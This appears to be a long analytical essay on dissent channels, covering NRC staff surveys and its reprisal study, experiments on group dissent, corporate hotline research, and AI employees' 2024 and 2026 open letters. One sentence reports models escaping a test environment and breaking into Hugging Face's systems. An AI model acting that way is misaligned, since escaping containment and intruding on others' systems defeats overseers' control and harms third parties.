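The first two rows show a large improvement, but nearly all of it came before 2009. In 2015, 20% of respondents said that within the past year they had heard of someone who got a negative reaction for raising a differing view. Their answers could refer to hundreds of separate incidents or to a few that many people had heard about.

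About 62% of employees said they would be willing to use non-concurrence or the DPO program in appropriate circumstances, and roughly 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% cited negative consequences, so fear of such consequences deterred about 12% of all respondents. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody asked the undecided, almost a quarter of the total, why they were unsure.

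Even simple results from these surveys can be reported backwards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) gives 15% as the share of staff who would use the DPO program, when it was the share who would not. The reprisal study may contain a similar mistake. It reports that about a third of staff in 2015 thought using the formal processes would harm their careers. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) puts the 2012 figure for the DPO program at nearly a fifth. Either fear had risen sharply or somebody misread the answers, an easy mistake because the survey asked whether staff agreed that the program had "no negative effect".

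A separate survey of federal employees found a slight improvement after that. In 2016, 65% of NRC respondents said they could raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences, and 20% disagreed. In 2017 the figures were 69% and 17%. The response rate also rose, from about 62% to 76%, so some of the change may be due to who answered.

### The reprisal study and its critic

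The reprisal study followed from the 2015 surveys. Renee Pedersen, who had managed the DPO and non-concurrence programs for many years, wrote it for the Office of Enforcement with ideas from other offices and the staff union. The agency circulated it internally in January 2018, the month she retired. She concluded that fear of reprisal might be keeping employees quiet, but that the data "does not conclusively identify that reprisal is pervasive at the agency".

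That conclusion offers limited reassurance because the NRC had never collected the data needed to settle the matter. Pedersen pointed out that the all-staff surveys had not asked employees whether they had suffered reprisal themselves, and that no office kept a central record of complaints. When her office asked around, it found what appeared to be five reports in three years and could not learn how they had ended. By contrast, the agency looked into all of the roughly 30 complaints it received each year about harassment based on characteristics such as race or sex. Its anti-harassment policy did not cover people harassed for a differing view.

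David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) that the same study proved the agency had a "chilled work environment". He relied on the NRC's own definitions, under which a chilling effect requires only a perception, not actual reprisal, and a chilled work environment exists when that perception is not isolated. He cited the 2015 survey and a leaked, uncensored page with the results of two surveys of people who had filed DPOs.

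The leaked page adds little because so few people seem to have answered the surveys. Its percentages for 2013 are multiples of one-ninth, such as 11% and 22%, so Lochbaum inferred that nine people had answered. If two of nine people report harm, the true share among all filers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%, even if the nine were a random sample, which they were not. In the 2016 survey, all the respondents said they had suffered a negative consequence, but every answer scored either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent, as Lochbaum admitted.

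The argument from the all-staff survey is stronger. The NRC has historically considered that a nuclear plant's managers may need to act when 20% or more of its workers say they fear retaliation. In the federal survey, the share of the NRC's own staff who feared retaliation was at that threshold in 2016 and slightly below it in 2017. Lochbaum sometimes exaggerated the problem by counting undecided people as fearful. He wrote in 2015 that 39 in 100 NRC workers did not believe they could take the truth up the chain, but he was counting everyone who had not agreed that they could. In the 2017 federal survey, 31% of staff did not agree that they could speak without fear, but almost half of that group had no view either way.

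Lochbaum also compared the agency with Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the NRC kept shut until 2004, partly because of the plant's poor safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with managers, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the formal dissent programs. The figures are close but measure quite different things, since an employee could be comfortable disagreeing with a manager and still not want to file a DPO.

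Lochbaum was right that the NRC met its own definition of a chilled work environment, but the definition is so broad that a few frightened employees could satisfy it, and most large organisations probably would too. Pedersen was also right that the data did not prove widespread reprisal. Employees may misread a manager's motive and wrongly believe they were punished, or they may be passed over for promotion as punishment and never find out why.

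#### What the agency did next

In its 2019 *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, the NRC said that the study was "not a consensus product" and that the agency would act on seven of the study's nine proposals. It planned to run a month-long campaign promoting its dissent programs and to set up a neutral way to establish the facts when an employee alleged retaliation.

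Comparing the two lists shows that the agency left out both an annual award for people who encouraged dissent and a panel to check proposed personnel actions for signs of retaliation. Leaving out the panel is odd because the NRC had recommended such reviews to nuclear companies in 2005, and Millstone had set up a board to do them during its recovery. Some members of the group that advised Pedersen had considered the panel unnecessary.

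Pedersen had also wanted the next all-staff survey to ask employees directly whether they had experienced reprisal. The agency suggested new questions about its dissent programs to the inspector general, but the survey planned for the 2019 fiscal year was postponed to 2020. In 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance repeated earlier requests for faster decisions and for "off-ramps" that settle disputes before they escalate.

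### Why the number of dissents means little

The number of filings alone doesn't show how well a dissent channel works, because it depends on how many disagreements arise, how many are settled by talking, and how many of the remaining dissenters are willing to file.

| Situation | Unsettled after talks | Willing to file | Dissents filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | Half | 10 |
| Managers get better at listening | 10 | Half | 5 |
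| Staff become afraid | 20 | A quarter | 5 |
| Staff become more confident | 20 | All | 20 |
| Informal talks break down | 40 | Half | 20 |

A fall from ten filings to five, or a rise to 20, could therefore be good or bad news. Senior managers and other staff broadly agreed on this when John Harrison, a process specialist in the Office of Enforcement, interviewed them in 2018. Harrison (2018) reported in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that they also said nobody could measure how many disagreements the NRC settled informally among the thousands of decisions it made each year.

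Looking at where people take their concerns may be more useful, as the NRC did at Millstone when it compared reports to the company with allegations to the regulator. Lochbaum claimed that in every year but one since he joined his organisation in 1996, more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all US nuclear plants combined. The employees may have distrusted the internal channels, but Lochbaum was also a well-known critic of the agency, which gave its unhappy employees a particular reason to call him.

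### The 2018 improvement project

Harrison's job was to make the DPO and non-concurrence processes more effective and less expensive. He reviewed earlier audits and surveys, read written comments, and interviewed senior managers, people who had taken part in disputes, and outsiders from the industry and the Union of Concerned Scientists. He collected more than 400 concerns and more than 200 suggestions. The number of concerns does not show how common any problem was, because one person could raise several and Harrison also included complaints from existing documents.

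Employees who had filed dissents worried mostly about effectiveness, including whether reviewers were independent, objective and qualified, while the officials who decided the cases worried mainly about efficiency. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge, since the agency had to improve its reviews while spending fewer staff hours on them. Data from the case-tracking system confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the others. Harrison therefore wanted the NRC to record how many hours each case took and which dissents made a positive difference.

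Several of his other proposals later appeared in the 2023 DPO rules, such as the Tiger Team of experts and the dissenter's own rating of safety significance. He also wanted to let officials decide some cases without a panel, for example when a dissenter repeated an old argument without new information.

#### Comparison with other organisations

The consultant who surveyed about 20 federal agencies for the 2002 review found their procedures less formal than the NRC's. Harrison used a closer comparison with four organisations, prepared by the firm LinkVisum in 2013.

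| Organisation | Practice | Harrison's response |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Staff can dissent anonymously | No change, because the NRC already allowed this for DPOs |
| NASA, the Food and Drug Administration's drug center and Pfizer | An ombudsman helps to settle disputes | Copy it |
| The Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organization | Staff can refuse to concur only with management directives, and only over serious concerns or flaws in the process | Reject it |
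| The Food and Drug Administration's drug center | Officials who go against a recommendation must explain why in writing | No change, because the NRC already required reasons |
| The Food and Drug Administration's drug center | Differing opinions are much more visible to staff | Copy it |
| Pfizer | Confidentiality is a priority | Reject it for non-concurrence as impractical |

Harrison thought that an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, would do more good than any other change. Many of the 400 concerns stemmed from poor communication and badly handled conflict, which a better panel would not fix. His response on anonymity is puzzling, because the auditors found in 2000 that the rules did not allow anonymous filings, and the 2023 rules do not either.

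The comparison mostly covered written procedures, so it cannot show whether dissenters fared better at NASA or Pfizer than at the NRC. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration measured performance only through staff surveys. The only evidence of a result came from the Food and Drug Administration, whose survey scores improved after it made differing opinions more visible. Harrison wanted the NRC to increase visibility too, by posting the follow-up actions from every case on an internal website.

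The managers he interviewed firmly opposed restrictions like those at the Federal Aviation Administration. They wanted to keep entry to both processes as open as it was and save time afterwards by matching the effort on each case to its importance. The NRC's March 2026 revision follows the second suggestion by ranking issues by safety significance, but its stricter check for issues the agency has already addressed could keep some dissents from entering the process.

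## Experiments on dissent and statistical studies of hotlines

The surveys of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff show that many employees feared the consequences of filing a dissent, but they cannot show whether more dissents would have improved the agency's judgments. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of that question by giving groups a problem with a known answer and controlling who disagrees. Accounting researchers have studied whether corporate hotlines, which take employees' reports of suspected misconduct, work and whether companies that receive more reports end up in less trouble.

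### Groups that disagree before they discuss

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, a group has all the facts it needs, but each member knows only some of them and prefers the wrong option. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among members. A later meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile.

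Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement would help by having 447 students act as an airline's hiring committees. Each three-member committee considered four candidates for a pilot's job. Every member saw all the strengths of the three weaker candidates but only a third of their weaknesses. For the best candidate, they saw all the weaknesses but only a third of the strengths.

| Candidate | Full record | What each member saw |
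|---|---|---|
| The best one | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Each of the others | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |

The students chose a candidate privately, and the researchers used those choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Each group then talked without notes until it reached a unanimous decision. Technical problems with the video recordings left 135 usable groups.

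| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |
| Scattered information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Scattered information, members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Scattered information, members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |

Disagreement seemed to help even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members compared preferences, saw that they matched and stopped without mentioning a single fact. The longer discussions brought out more information about the best candidate, which statistically accounted for nearly all of the benefit. One dissenter against two helped about as much as a three-way split.

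The difference between 7% and 26% would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if just one more of the groups that agreed had chosen correctly. The researchers also couldn't assign students entirely at random, because they needed people who already held particular preferences. The benefit of having someone who was right is much clearer, although 16 of the 42 groups with such a member still chose wrongly.

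### When disagreement did not help

Stasser and Titus had also expected conflict to help, but it didn't. In some of their four-person groups, they gave two members information that favoured one wrong option and the other two information that favoured a different wrong one. Only 12% of these groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose members all had information that favoured the same wrong option.

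Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offered two explanations. Two equal camps may influence each other less than a lone dissenter influences a majority. Stasser and Titus's experiment may also have created too little of the intended disagreement, since people don't always draw the conclusion that their information favours. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the planned mixture of preferences.

Another experiment gave a mixed result. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) asked groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups that initially agreed chose the best candidate, and only 5% of those with a single dissenter did. When all three members disagreed, 50% of groups chose the best candidate, but each member of these groups had started with a different preference, so one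 of them already preferred the best candidate.

The lone dissenter may have had so little effect because the best professor's advantage was smaller than the best pilot's, so the group had to bring up more of the evidence to see that advantage. This is discouraging for risk estimates, where the evidence is seldom clear-cut.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation where nobody disagrees could ask someone to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, has compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. She described her first experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Groups of four, separated by partitions and communicating by computer, considered how much money to award an injured person. Each participant favoured a low award and read scripted messages that supposedly came from the other three. In some groups,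 one of the three argued for a high award. Participants believed either that the dissenter really held this view or that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to argue for it.

Participants faced the same arguments from either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. Afterwards, those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

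Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's view. The sincere dissenter was more effective at prompting good solutions to a management problem than all three, including the advocate known to agree with the assigned position. Nemeth suggested that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot persuade that person to change sides.

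Neither experiment's task had a correct answer, so more balanced thoughts and more creative solutions may not have meant better judgments. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues with 201 employees and managers instead of students, measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, but a less biased search does not guarantee a better decision either.

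Other evidence favors devil's advocates. In an experiment reported in *Devil's Advocates* (Roberto, 2012), groups had to solve a murder mystery from scattered clues, and those with an assigned devil's advocate did much better than those without one. An advocate who questioned assumptions could prompt people to mention clues that nobody else had, whereas in Nemeth's experiments the other side's arguments came from a script. Roberto did not compare the advocates with sincere dissenters, so the result doesn't show that pretending to disagree works just as well.

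Real dissent and an assigned devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups with both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action. An organisation could reasonably assign someone to challenge every major risk estimate, but it would still need to hear from the engineer who thinks the estimate is wrong.

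### From student committees to risk estimates

The students choosing a pilot knew that one candidate was clearly the best, and they could win a music voucher for finding that person. Engineers who estimate the frequency of a rare accident may never learn the right answer. They have months to look up facts that a student had to remember, which could make a dissenter less necessary. They also have careers to protect, so they may keep quiet where a student would speak. In a closer test, engineers would estimate failure rates already known from test records, with and without a dissenting colleague.

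Most of these experiments also differ from the differing professional opinion (DPO) process in timing. Participants disagreed before the group had decided, as staff do in the NRC's non-concurrence process for drafts, whereas a DPO comes after the agency has adopted its position. Mellody predicts in *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* that groups will welcome dissent most when consensus is moderate and will prefer agreement when consensus is weak or strong. If this is right, a DPO comes at a bad time for a fair hearing, which is a reason to have reviewers who were not part of the consensus.

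A pilot study from 2026, *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, used a form of late dissent. In each mock jury, a trained actor voted against the other five jurors if they had all reached the same verdict, and otherwise could vote as she liked. The effect of her dissent is hard to isolate because the juries she had to oppose were also the ones that had found the case easy to agree on.

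### Testing hotlines by using them

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed US companies to let employees report accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested whether these hotlines work by sending inquiries to 250 companies chosen at random from 685 large ones. The inquiries covered four situations: a possible bribe, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination. Soltes asked for advice in each one so that hotline staff would have a question to answer.

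A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken web link or an email address that bounced messages. One "anonymous" hotline accepted emails only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. These findings don't depend on a theory of why companies differ, because a disconnected line blocks reports even when the managers are good.

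Soltes reported in *Paper Versus Practice* (2020) that most companies answered the inquiries they received, but about 10% failed to respond promptly. The sample probably makes hotlines in general look better than they are, because large companies are more likely to have compliance specialists.

A prompt answer isn't necessarily sound. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for a child's school, and might later vote on zoning decisions that affected the company. Most companies asked for more details. Of the 46 that gave a definite answer without more details, about half approved the request and half refused it.

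Even when a hotline responds to a report, the company may not investigate it. Soltes quoted an audit manager at the security company ADT, which had received more than seven hotline calls over two years about what turned out to be a single theft scheme. The manager estimated that investigating the first call could have limited the loss to $7,000, but it grew to more than $100,000.

The 2018 version also found that 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, and that companies with signs of weak financial controls were more likely to do so. These companies may have wanted to hide problems, or they may have wanted names because anonymous reports are harder to investigate.

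### Internal reports and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million hotline reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in both. A rise in reports therefore does not necessarily mean that misconduct has risen.

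Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

| For one standard deviation more use | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
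| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

The one-year effect on lawsuits is modest: a company that would otherwise have 25 pending would have about 24. The draft also found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines had more employees reporting to regulators, which should reassure managers who worry that encouraging complaints will lead employees to take them outside the company.

Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers fix problems before they reach court. They point out that if serious misconduct were driving both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they had fewer. This is a good argument against that explanation, but good management could still produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Their draft found that companies with busy hotlines were more profitable and, among a subset of large companies, better governed.

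Suppose hotlines have no effect, well-run companies face one lawsuit a year, and badly run ones face two. Employees at well-run companies are also more willing to report.

| | Busy hotline | Quiet hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 80 | 20 |
| Badly run companies | 20 | 80 |
| Total lawsuits a year | 80 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120 | 20 × 1 + 80 × 2 = 180 |
| Lawsuits per company | 1.2 | 1.8 |

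Companies with busy hotlines have a third fewer lawsuits, even though the hotlines had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar profits and governance, but no set of accounts fully measures how well managers treat their staff. A hotline provider could get better evidence by advertising the hotline heavily at randomly chosen offices and comparing later outcomes there with those at the other offices.

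The study also compared companies that used their reporting systems more with companies that used them less, so it provides little evidence about what happens when nobody calls a hotline or when managers ignore the people who do. In November 2016, employees of the medical company MiMedx reported illegal accounting practices to company officials. MiMedx denied the allegations and sued two of the employees, but an internal investigation later confirmed the misconduct, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

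A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of a reporting system from the effect of a company's managers. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) used this method to study organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it describes as the usual practice. The warning in its title is a reason not to assume that every reporting system is better than none.

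Even proof that hotlines affect lawsuits would be weak evidence about channels for disputing risk estimates, because hotlines mostly receive complaints about problems like harassment, theft and workplace safety, not technical disagreements.

Reactor accidents are also too rare for researchers to repeat the study with them in place of lawsuits. If a dissent channel halved each reactor's accident probability from 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred reactors would go from about one accident a century to one every two centuries, and nobody could detect that difference in time to use it. A practical study would have to count something more frequent, such as errors in a risk analysis that colleagues corrected because someone had objected.

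## Testimony from AI company staff and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

The NRC has case files and staff surveys going back decades, but outsiders learn about disagreement inside frontier AI companies mostly from employees who write open letters, resign or talk to reporters. The best known of these letters followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Until May 2024, people who left the company could lose their vested equity (a stake they had already earned) unless they promised never to criticise OpenAI or mention the agreement, according to a Vox report that Willison quoted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left that spring. He expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. After the Vox report, OpenAI apologised, said it would not cancel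 anyone's vested equity and promised to release former employees from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual, NBC Los Angeles reported.

### The signatories and their argument

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Five of the thirteen still worked at those companies. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, so Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give a name. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employers, and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected Nanda's statement and several others in *OpenAI #8*. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

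The signatories wrote that AI companies know things outsiders don't about what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the various risks are. In their view, companies had weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories argued that until governments could oversee the companies effectively, staff would be among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.

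In 2024, before California and other states began to legislate, whistleblower law gave the signatories little help. It mainly protected people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were unregulated. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of commitments on testing for dangerous capabilities. If managers gave the team responsible for the tests too little time to do them, they might break a public promise without breaking any law, and the team could complain only to OpenAI.

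Some signatories also feared retaliation. OpenAI had recently fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. By his account, he sent the board a memo about poor security after a serious incident, and HR gave him an official warning for it. He says the company later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, but Aschenbrenner says he had removed the confidential parts of the document he shared. More than a week after Aschenbrenner went public, Mowshowitz had found no reply from OpenAI. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, a route to the board is of little use to employees whom managers can identify.

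### The four principles

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles, which differ in what staff could reveal and to whom. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, explained them in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* with examples from an imaginary company, AICorp. He defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, which is broad enough to cover a disputed risk estimate.

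| Principle | Information that staff could share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Public information and their own opinions | Anyone |
| 2. An anonymous process | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | The same, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Those three and the public |
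| 4. Protection for going public | All confidential information related to a concern | The public, if other processes have failed |

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish critics by interfering with their vested benefits. Saunders cited OpenAI's exit agreements as a bad example. He complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it might stop critics from ever selling their equity. Employees could sell only in sales that the company organised, so it could make a critic's equity almost worthless by excluding them from those sales, without taking the equity away. In at least two of the sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting that Mowshowitz quoted.

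Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The letter doesn't define "verifiably", but presumably staff should be able to check that nobody can trace them, without relying on the company's word. In Saunders's good example, a report goes at the same time to every member of AICorp's board, to someone at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the concern is relevant there, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers, so no single recipient can suppress it. In the bad example, a phone line leads to one board member, who can tell who is calling and may try to keep an embarrassing concern quiet. Saunders also thought staff would be abusing the process if they submitted trade secrets unrelated to a concern in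 the hope of a leak.

He wanted the independent organisation to be credible enough to announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. The announcement would warn the public without revealing secrets, though people would have to trust the organisation's judgment. Two-way messaging would also let reviewers question an anonymous author.

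The third principle is that companies should have a culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. In one of Saunders's examples, AICorp encourages employees to post every month about how its safety work is going, including the problems. This is good practice unless managers quietly reprimand anyone who posts something negative, in which case outsiders will see only praise and may mistake it for the staff's honest opinion. In Saunders's examples, employees can also misuse these posts, for instance by attacking a manager over an unrelated matter.

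The fourth principle would protect staff who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed. Under it, staff should first try an adequate anonymous process of the kind described in the second principle, but until their company has one, they should be free to go to the public. In Saunders's good example, AICorp's own rules require it to say within 30 days how it will address a concern. An employee called Eve waits 30 days, hears nothing and talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. In the bad example, Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

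If AICorp never replies to Eve, the process has clearly failed. But suppose it replies on day 29 that its experts considered her argument and disagree with it. Eve may think the process has failed, while AICorp thinks it has worked, and the letter doesn't say who decides. Disputes over risk estimates will often end this way, because competent people can still disagree after a fair review.

### What the letter does not ask for

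The signatories mainly wanted to get information past company managers. They asked for little of what a dissent channel does after someone objects. The letter does not require experts to review a disputed estimate, or the company to give reasons for its answer, allow an appeal or keep a record of the dispute. Saunders's proposal that AICorp reply within 30 days is the closest thing to a duty to answer, but it appears only in his commentary, and AICorp would only have to say how it would address the concern.

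Suppose Eve thinks AICorp has underestimated the risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the testers stopped after a few failed attempts at each task. Under the letter's principles, she could tell the board, a regulator and an outside expert, and AICorp could not punish her for it. But nobody would have to rerun the tests, whereas at the NRC she could normally get a panel review and a reasoned decision.

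Internal review and outside routes are compatible, since NRC employees have both. The signatories may have focused on outside routes because they did not trust the companies to judge their own work. Saunders wrote that the principles should let people address concerns without having to trust the company. Even a thorough review by AICorp's own staff would not meet that standard.

### Objections and replies

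Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said whistleblower protections had to exist but called the letter a serious mistake. In his view, it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgment, which could be dangerous in itself. He thought a promise to let staff discuss risk without disclosing confidential material would have been enough. He also thought the letter threatened an informal bargain under which company leaders let employees talk publicly about catastrophic risk as long as they kept company secrets. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to sabotage a launch or criticise it afterwards.

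The letter supports part of this objection. Under the fourth principle, staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate process exists, try it first. But the signatories evidently thought no such process existed yet, so until one did, staff would have had to judge for themselves what to publish. Achiam's objection was more accurate about this interim period than about the arrangement the signatories wanted.

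Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam about the meetings. She said colleagues had invited her to launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is a good reply to the idea that colleagues always avoid people who might object, but a weaker one to Achiam's worry about leaks, because she was describing objections she made inside the company.

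Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He suggested that staff who believe the danger is great enough should break the rules and accept the consequences, but that companies should at least not sue or blacklist them. This approach relies on people willing to make large sacrifices. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements, and the public learned about the agreements only after Kokotajlo refused to sign.

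Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories gave few details about what the companies were doing wrong. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

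Hilton pointed out that employees who disclosed confidential information might still face dismissal and a lawsuit for damages, even though OpenAI had dropped its threat to their equity. In CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a critic at a Northwestern University research centre underestimated this legal risk, arguing that the former employees should speak up immediately because they were talented and would always find something to do.

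### How the companies responded

OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was important. In Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), a spokesperson pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. The company also warned that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and harm the United States' lead in AI. In this response, it did not commit to the four principles or mention any route from the hotline to regulators or outside experts. Google declined to comment.

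According to AIWI, Anthropic began removing similar terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley (2024) then wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the agreements might be stopping employees from giving regulators information they were legally allowed to report.

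AIWI reports that Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory from OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, so signing evidently did not end their careers in the industry. But both had left OpenAI before they signed, so their experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to the four anonymous signatories still employed there if they had been named.

### The July 2026 letter

Two years later, far more employees signed a letter, but their employers supported it. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They worried that AI systems might soon take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not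 ask any company to slow down immediately. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

For many employees, signing was not dissent. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A copy of the first day's list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (about 24%) were anonymous. In 2024, four of the five current employees who signed did so anonymously. Employees are probably more willing to give their names when their bosses agree with them, so 24% is still strikingly high.

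The list kept growing, and reached 1,324 names by early August, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz quoted a count from the first evening in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*:

| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | About 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | About 10,200 |

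These shares are rough because they rely on LinkedIn profiles rather than staff lists, and the Google signatories included at least one person from its cloud business. The higher share at Anthropic also does not prove that its staff were three times as worried as OpenAI's. Anthropic may attract people who worry about AI risk, or its staff may have found it easier to sign a letter that several of the company's founders had signed.

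The signatories also disagreed with each other. Seventy left public comments on the letter's website. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that companies had to slow down to survive, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that badly designed limits could do more harm than good. Achiam also signed and hoped that any new government powers would not be excessive.

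Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it brought in people who disagreed about the size of the danger. That breadth helps a petition but makes it a poor measure of risk, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign as easily as someone who puts it at 50%. A signature also does not show whether a company's official rating is wrong.

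An earlier letter in 2026 was closer to dissent. In it, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. But they were challenging a possible business decision rather than an estimate of risk.

### A resignation in September 2026

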